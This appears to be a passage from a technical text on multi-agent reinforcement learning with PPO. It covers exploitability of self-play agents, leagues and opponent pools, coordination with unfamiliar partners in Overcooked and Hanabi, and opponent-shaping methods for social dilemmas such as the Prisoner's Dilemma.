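On the left, the league's best agent had a rating 600 points above that of independent PPO, which corresponds to winning about 97% of games. Yet exploiters beat the two agents almost equally often, with a difference smaller than the variation between runs. People could also beat the trained agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as holding a defensive posture and kicking low at the right moment.

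The league trained for 14 times as many steps as independent PPO, which the team stopped training once its ratings levelled off. All five methods might have become harder to exploit with much more training. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026), a thesis that reprints the same results, adds that the reward by default counted damage dealt three times as much as damage received. The training game was therefore not zero-sum, as in Territory Paint Wars, and may have taught the agents to attack when they should have defended.

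Changing the rules can also make a player exploitable. Kujur (2026), in *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, removed one player's options halfway through training. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the restricted player had to check and then fold to any bet. A player trained by Q-learning then lost 0.93 chips per hand, compared with 0.07 when it could still choose whether to call.

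The study used only a simplified form of PPO, with a table instead of a network, and ran it five times. The restricted player lost 0.50 chips per hand, exactly as much as it would lose to an opponent who bet at random. Such an opponent bets half the time and wins one chip when it does. The rest of the time, the outcome depends on the cards and neither side gains on average. The PPO opponent had apparently not learned to exploit the restriction, so the result provides little evidence about how PPO agents collapse.

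### Choosing better opponents

Most remedies for co-adaptation change who the agent trains against, but their costs differ widely:

| Remedy | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed opponent in some games | Keeps one outside style in the training data | Almost none |
| Opponent pool | Keeps past styles in the data | Fewer games against the newest opponent |
| Prioritised sampling | Favours pool members that the agent has trouble beating | Keeping track of results |
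| Population | Trains several opponents from different starting points | A full training run per opponent |
| League with exploiters | Trains new opponents to find current weaknesses | Many extra learners |

OpenAI Five played 20% of its games against a pool of its past versions, but other experiments give mixed support for such pools. In Street Fighter, agents trained against evenly sampled past versions were rated no higher than agents trained with independent PPO, despite training for more than five times as many steps. In Big 2, an agent that Patwa trained against past versions won 40.6% of games against the hand-written program, while one trained against its current self won 43.5%, a gap that chance could explain. Patwa suggests that older opponents dilute the training signal when training is short, and that a pool might help in a longer run.

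A pool of past opponents also contains only playing styles that self-play has already produced. The policies that Gleave and colleagues attacked had trained against past versions of their opponents, but none of those versions had learned to win by lying down.

*Prioritised sampling* is meant to reduce the time an agent spends training against opponents it can already beat. Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used it with MAPPO to train three simulated drones to catch a fourth. They chose each past opponent with a probability proportional to (1 − w)², where w is the agent's score against that opponent. The pursuers scored more for a quick catch than for a slow one. If an agent scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 against three opponents, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so it faces them 1%, 28% and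 71% of the time.

Half the games used this rule and the other half used the latest opponent. The program added a policy to the pool only once that policy performed well enough against the entire opposing pool. Training took about five and a half hours on one consumer graphics card, with five billion steps for each side.

The table shows how often pursuers from three training methods caught three kinds of evader, over 10,000 games per pairing:

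| Pursuers trained against | Scripted evader | Evader trained against latest pursuers | Evader trained with prioritised pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted evader | 65% | 23% | 4% |
| Latest evader | 69% | 51% | 23% |
| Prioritised pool | 88% | 93% | 88% |

Pursuers that trained only against a scripted evader almost never caught the best learned one. Those trained with the prioritised pool did well against all three evaders, and were better at catching the latest-opponent evader than the pursuers that had trained alongside it. This is the strongest evidence here for combining PPO with a pool. But the comparison does not include a pool with even sampling, so it can't show how much the priorities contributed. Training a new evader against the frozen pursuers would be a harder test.

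### Leagues

Sampling rules can only choose among existing opponents, whereas a league also creates new ones. The best-known league trained DeepMind's AlphaStar, which did not use PPO. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) describes the three kinds of agent in that league. *Main agents* are meant to become strong all-round players, and they play against past versions and other league members chosen by prioritised sampling. A *main exploiter* trains only against the latest main agent and then joins the pool, so the main agent has to fix whatever weakness the exploiter found. *League exploiters* look for weaknesses shared across the whole league.

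Exploiters can be narrow specialists because their purpose is to expose a flaw, not to play well in general. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) describes a simpler league that resets its exploiter every generation before training it against the newest main agent. The reset probably makes the exploiter less likely to repeat its previous attack.

The method in effect repeats Gleave and colleagues' attack and retraining many times, which takes a lot of computation. *TStarBot-X* (2020) reports a StarCraft II league that ran for 57 days and played 25.7 million matches. The league used 96 graphics processors for training, 64 for eight exploiters and 32 for the main agent, and another 48 to run the networks during play. It produced 583 agents, of which 452 were exploiters.

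The Street Fighter results show that a smaller league can produce highly rated PPO agents without making them hard to exploit. It is still unknown whether a larger league would do better, because nobody has run the same exploiter test on PPO agents from a league the size of AlphaStar's.

Designs that use less compute get some of their variety from handmade opponents. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains a poker agent with PPO against three sets of opponents. One is a small league in which a new version of the agent replaces the lowest-rated member if it has a higher rating. Such a league discards weak but unusual styles, so training also uses a longer record of past versions and a set of deliberately flawed players, some too aggressive and others too cautious. Designing the flawed players requires knowledge of the game, and they cover only the mistakes their designers thought of.

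### Testing against outsiders

Singh recommends testing self-play agents regularly against a fixed outside opponent. Such testing does not prevent overfitting, but it takes little effort. A test of 100 games has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which is easily small enough to detect a fall from 73.5% to 21.6%.

A fixed opponent can reveal only the weaknesses that its style exposes. The runner that lost 86% of its games to the adversary won more than 99% against random blockers, so it would easily have passed Singh's test. Training an exploiter is a much stricter check, and it took Gleave and colleagues about eight hours on four processor cores. An exploiter's failure does not prove that the policy is safe, because a longer or better search might find a strategy that beats it.

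## Unfamiliar partners and conflicting incentives

Teammates who trained together may rely on habits that nobody else shares, so in a cooperative game an ordinary stranger can expose a policy's weaknesses by accident, whereas an adversary has to search for them. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why unfamiliar players are less of a problem in competition. If an agent has prepared for the best possible opponent in a zero-sum game, a real opponent's mistakes can only help it. In a cooperative game, a partner's mistakes hurt both players, especially when the agent's plan depended on the partner doing the right thing.

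### Two buttons

Suppose two players each press a left or right button without seeing the other's choice. Both earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. PPO pushes each player towards whichever button the other already prefers, so training turns a small initial preference that arose by chance into a fixed rule.

One pair may settle on left and another, trained separately, on right:

| | Partner from pair A | Partner from pair B |
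|---|---|---|
| Player from pair A (left) | 1 | 0 |
| Player from pair B (right) | 0 | 1 |

Both pairs score every time, but a mixed pair never does. If every pair is equally likely to settle on either button, strangers match half the time, which is no better than pressing at random. Researchers call play between separately trained agents *cross-play*. They call the goal of cooperating with a stranger at the first attempt *zero-shot coordination*.

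Self-play can also lead agents away from a safe choice. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two players score only if they pull the same one of ten levers. Nine levers are worth 1 and the other is worth 0.9. A pair that trains together settles on one of the nine and scores 1. Agents that trained separately, each favouring one of the nine, match only one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. They would score 0.9 if both pulled the 0.9 lever.

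Other-play addresses this by randomly relabelling the interchangeable parts of the game for each player during training. One player's first lever may be the other's fourth, so a rule like "pull the first lever" stops working. The odd lever is the only one both players can still recognise.

### Cooking with people

Carroll and colleagues tested PPO with human partners in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it for a shared reward of 20 points. The team trained some PPO agents in self-play on five kitchen layouts, and others with a partner network that it had trained to imitate recorded human players. The unfamiliar partner in tests was a second imitation network, trained on different recordings.

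The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves, but with the unfamiliar partner they struggled to match even an agent that imitated people. The PPO agents that had trained with the human model did much better with that partner. Training a population of agents together did not solve the problem, presumably because none of those agents played like a person.

The team then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five layouts with one type of agent. The agents trained with the human model scored higher than the self-play agents on three layouts and about the same as the best of the others on the remaining two. The gap was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the self-play agents, which would mean that the joint scores make those agents look better than they are.

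The reported failures resemble the one in the button game. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents acted as if everyone would go round in one direction, and kept colliding with their human partner until the person gave way. In another kitchen, the agents used only one of two pots and waited beside it while their human partner filled the other.

Carroll and colleagues trained a separate agent for each kitchen, and wondered whether training on many kitchens would produce more general habits. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) varied both the kitchens and the partners. The researchers trained a set of self-play agents on randomly generated kitchens, keeping early, weaker versions as well as finished ones. They then used PPO to train a new agent with these partners. Its network also had to predict the next state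 of the game, which requires anticipating the partner's actions.

This agent played with 73 people in two kitchens it had never seen, and scored higher than five earlier methods, four of which had trained on those kitchens. Training on varied layouts alone was not enough for agents to play well with new partners. In a simpler game, where two agents must both walk to the same one of two goals, agents trained in self-play on many layouts did well with familiar partners. With a new partner on a new layout, they scored about half as much as the agent trained with varied partners.

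### Strangers at Hanabi

Hanabi players can agree on hidden meanings for hints, so strong teams may depend heavily on these conventions. Hu and colleagues found one agent that used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while a separately trained partner took it to mean "play your second card". Their self-play agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with the partners they had trained with and 2.52 with partners they had not trained with. Those agents were not trained with PPO, but IPPO can fail in the same way.

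Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, found that a single setting can almost remove the problem. They trained IPPO with an entropy weight of 0.01 and again with a weight of 0.05, or 0.08 for five players:

| Players | Low entropy, own partners | Low entropy, strangers | Higher entropy, own partners | Higher entropy, strangers |
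|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

An experimenter who looked only at scores with familiar partners would have chosen the lower weight every time.

A three-button game from the same paper shows why entropy helps. Each player earns 2 if both press the first button or both press the second, and −2 if they press one of each. If either presses the third, both earn 1. With a weak entropy bonus, pairs settle on the first or second button, so agents from different pairs earn 2 or −2 when they play together, averaging 0. A strong bonus keeps each player close to random during training. Against a random partner, pressing the first or second button earns an average of (2 − 2 + 1) / 3, or 0.33, while the third always earns 1, so every pair comes to favour the third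 button. After training, the agents always take their most likely action, which removes the remaining randomness.

Forkel and colleagues prove that above some entropy weight, every starting point leads to the same joint policy. The proof covers policies stored as tables and exact gradients followed in infinitely small steps, so it doesn't strictly apply to PPO. The shared policy may also be a poor one. In the two-button game, the agents would press at random. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, the performance gap between training partners and strangers closed only when the entropy bonus was so strong that the agents could hardly learn.

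The unfamiliar partners in these tests were trained by the same program with different random seeds, which might make them unusually compatible. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, checked this in Yokai by training agents with other-play and 11 variants of IPPO. Partners from different variants averaged 4.85 points, and separately trained partners from the same variant averaged 4.89, a difference well within the margin of error.

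Playing well with people is harder for agents than playing well with other copies of the same algorithm. One self-play agent in the study by Hu and colleagues averaged 20.99 points with separately trained versions of itself. With 20 members of a board-game club, it averaged only 9.15, while an other-play agent averaged 15.75. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) introduced a method that avoids hidden meanings, and its simplest agents averaged 20.41 with each other in three-player games but 13.10 with a program that imitates human players. Agents need to agree with each other to play well with strangers, but they can do so without learning the conventions that people use.

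### Does IPPO learn the game or the team?

*IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (LeRoy and Kolb, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. LeRoy and Kolb trained teams of two drones and two observers to catch moving targets. When an observer finds a target, nearby drones can see it too. IPPO teams averaged 125 points with their usual members and 129 when an agent trained with a different algorithm, double deep Q-learning, replaced one member.

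LeRoy and Kolb suggest that IPPO agents learn general skills because their teammates keep changing during training, which prevents fixed habits. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Hanabi agents' partners also changed throughout training, yet at low entropy the four-player teams scored only 0.31 with unfamiliar partners.

The difference between the games is a more likely reason. The simulator automatically shares what an observer finds, so the team doesn't need to develop signals for reporting it, whereas Hanabi players have to work out what a hint means. Any observer that finds targets is therefore useful to any drone. The test was also easier, because three of the four team members stayed the same.

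The scores varied so much that the test could have missed a real loss. Their standard deviations were 142 and 154 points, so even with 100 games in each condition, the margin of error on the difference would be about 41 points. A training method that rotated teammates scored 175 with the new teammate, but it needed three times as many steps in total, and its lead over IPPO was not statistically significant. PPO with shared networks did badly with unfamiliar teammates, but it had not learned the task even with its own team, scoring −4.

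### Why selfish learners stop cooperating

Partners who share a reward benefit from agreeing, but each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma has an incentive to defect. *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) used a version in which cooperating takes 2 points from a player and gives the other player 4. If both cooperate, each earns 2, and if both defect, each earns 0. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator loses 2.

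Suppose the players cooperate with probabilities p and q, regardless of earlier rounds. Player 1's average reward is then 4q − 2p. If player 1 treats q as fixed, the slope of its reward with respect to p is −2, so it learns to cooperate less, and player 2 does the same. If both start at 0.5, each earns an average of 1 point per round. Once both always defect, they earn nothing, and smaller learning steps only delay this outcome.

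Repeating the game allows a better outcome. Suppose there is a 90% chance of another round after each one, and player 2 uses *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. Always cooperating earns player 1 an average of 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20 points, while always defecting earns 4. Plain reinforcement learning can learn to cooperate here because the partner's strategy is fixed and already rewards cooperation.

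Two untrained learners don't give each other this reward. Let d be the increase in player 2's probability of cooperating when player 1 cooperated in the previous round instead of defecting. By cooperating, player 1 loses 2 points now and gains an average of 0.9 × 4 × d = 3.6d in the next round, so it gains more than it loses only if d is above 0.56. A network with random starting weights has a d close to 0, so both players learn to defect before either has learned to reciprocate. Once they always defect, neither encounters any cooperation that it could learn to reciprocate.

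### Learning without knowing who is a friend

Baker trained PPO agents on this game, and the purely selfish ones learned to always defect. To change this, Baker made the agents share their rewards to a random extent in each training game. Suppose an agent's reward is (1 − w) times its own points plus w times its partner's. Cooperating then changes its immediate reward by −2(1 − w) + 4w = 6w − 2, which is positive when w is above 1/3. Each agent received only a noisy estimate of how the rewards were shared, and some estimates were much noisier than others. An agent that couldn't tell from its estimate whether its partner shared its interests had to judge by the partner's behaviour.

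For the tests, Baker removed the sharing and the noise, so the agents played the original selfish game. They cooperated with copies of themselves. They also defected more often against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated, which showed that they had learned to reciprocate. Reciprocity was less stable when agents trained without uncertainty, and it also required them to have different information and to play some training games against past versions. It never appeared when agents trained with equally shared rewards and no uncertainty about the sharing.

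In a three-player version, one agent watched the others play before meeting one of them for the first time. It was usually harsher toward a player it had seen defect than toward one it had seen cooperate, which is a simple form of reputation. Agents were less successful at keeping track of several players over a longer period.

Cooperation between two agents can come at the expense of a third. Baker also trained three simulated bodies to survive in an area with enough food for two. Deaths were spread fairly evenly among selfish agents. After training with uncertain reward sharing, the agents died less often overall, but one agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in a game because the other two worked together to keep it from the food.

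### Shaping the other learner

Baker changed the training games and left PPO unchanged. *Opponent shaping* instead changes the learning rule, so that an agent accounts for how its behaviour will affect what the other player learns.

In the example above, let d now measure how strongly player 1 reciprocates. Player 2's incentive to cooperate is then 3.6d − 2, which player 1 can make positive by reciprocating more. A learner that treats player 2 as fixed overlooks this benefit. The method in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), known as LOLA, includes it by maximising

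V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂(θ₁)),

where V₁ is player 1's expected return, θ₁ and θ₂ are the players' network weights, and Δθ₂ is the learning step that player 2 is about to take. That step depends on θ₁, so player 1 can adjust its own policy to steer it. Two LOLA agents learn to play something close to tit-for-tat, as *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) recounts.

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) notes that LOLA looks only a few learning steps ahead, assumes that the other player does not shape in return, and needs to differentiate through the other player's learning algorithm. The paper's alternative, M-FOS, treats a whole episode as a single move in a larger game. The state of the larger game is both players' current policies, and M-FOS moves by choosing its own policy for the next episode. Standard reinforcement learning can then learn which sequences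 of policies lead the other player to adopt policies that benefit M-FOS.

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) introduced a form of shaping that fits inside PPO's clipped objective. It replaces player 1's advantage at step t with

A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) × [γA₁(t−1) + γ²A₁(t−2) + …],

where A₂ is the other player's advantage and β sets the strength of the shaping. The sum in brackets is positive if things have been going well for player 1, and actions that help the other player then become more attractive.

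In the game above, suppose that β = 1, γ = 0.9 and both players have so far cooperated at random half the time. Cooperating now has an average advantage of −1 for player 1 and +2 for player 2. If both cooperated in the only previous round, player 1's advantage there was +1, and the new total is −1 + 0.81 × 2 × 1 = +0.62, so the update encourages player 1 to cooperate. If player 2 defected while player 1 cooperated, that earlier advantage was −3 and the total is −5.86, so the update discourages cooperation. The rule thus favours cooperating after the other player has cooperated and defecting after they have defected, much like tit-for-tat.

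In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to language models. They first trained several open models in three social dilemmas with GRPO, a relative of PPO that replaces the critic with the average result of a group of games. The models became greedy in all three, even though they had learned from human text full of cooperative norms. Models trained with Advantage Alignment earned more together, and a greedy learner trained against a frozen copy of one could not exploit it. The method needs the other player's advantages only during training, but a competing company would be unlikely to provide them.

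In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed the need for inside information about the other player once the shaping rule has been trained. Their system, DUOS, trains one network to act as the learning rule for another, and this rule uses only the agent's own payoffs and what the agent observes during play. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of DUOS cooperated in 99.8% of their final rounds.

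DUOS used the same ability to exploit a simple learner. By the end of 50 matches, the learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in 16.4%. When the team replayed the matches with DUOS using its final policy from the start, the learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds. The learner's cooperation therefore depended on how DUOS changed its policy over time, not on the final policy alone.

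DUOS had the best average score across five games among the methods that played all of them. The ranking leaves out Advantage Alignment because Lee and colleagues could not reproduce its published results. Shaping did not always lead to agreement. In Chicken, where two drivers both score 0 if neither swerves, DUOS and two rival shaping methods mostly crashed into each other. In Coin Game, a small grid world with many more states, DUOS's rule reduced to an ordinary policy gradient with no shaping.

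### When plain PPO is enough

PPO needs no shaping term if cooperating already earns an agent more reward with the partners it encounters. Simulated drivers learn to avoid each other because a crash is bad for both. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, cooperating earns more if the partner reciprocates strongly or the players share enough of their rewards. However, permanent sharing can leave an agent easy to exploit because it always cooperates.

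Cooperation is hard to learn for two selfish agents that start with no habit of reciprocity. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that ordinary policy gradients can still produce it if the agents train with a varied enough set of partners. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy. It could remember all 100 rounds of a game but didn't know which kind of partner it was facing. Agents trained with A2C, a simpler relative of PPO, learned to cooperate with each other. When the team removed the fixed strategies, or told the agents who their partner was, the agents defected.

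Weis and colleagues traced the cause by training the stages separately with a second algorithm. Training with varied partners taught an agent to work out whom it was playing and adapt within the game. Because the agent adapted, a new learner trained against it learned to make it cooperate on unfair terms. When two learners with this skill played each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

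Baker's PPO agents needed similar conditions: memory, uncertainty about the partner, and partners that behaved differently from game to game. PPO would probably also succeed in the experiment by Weis and colleagues, but they did not test it, and their game had only two players with two actions each.
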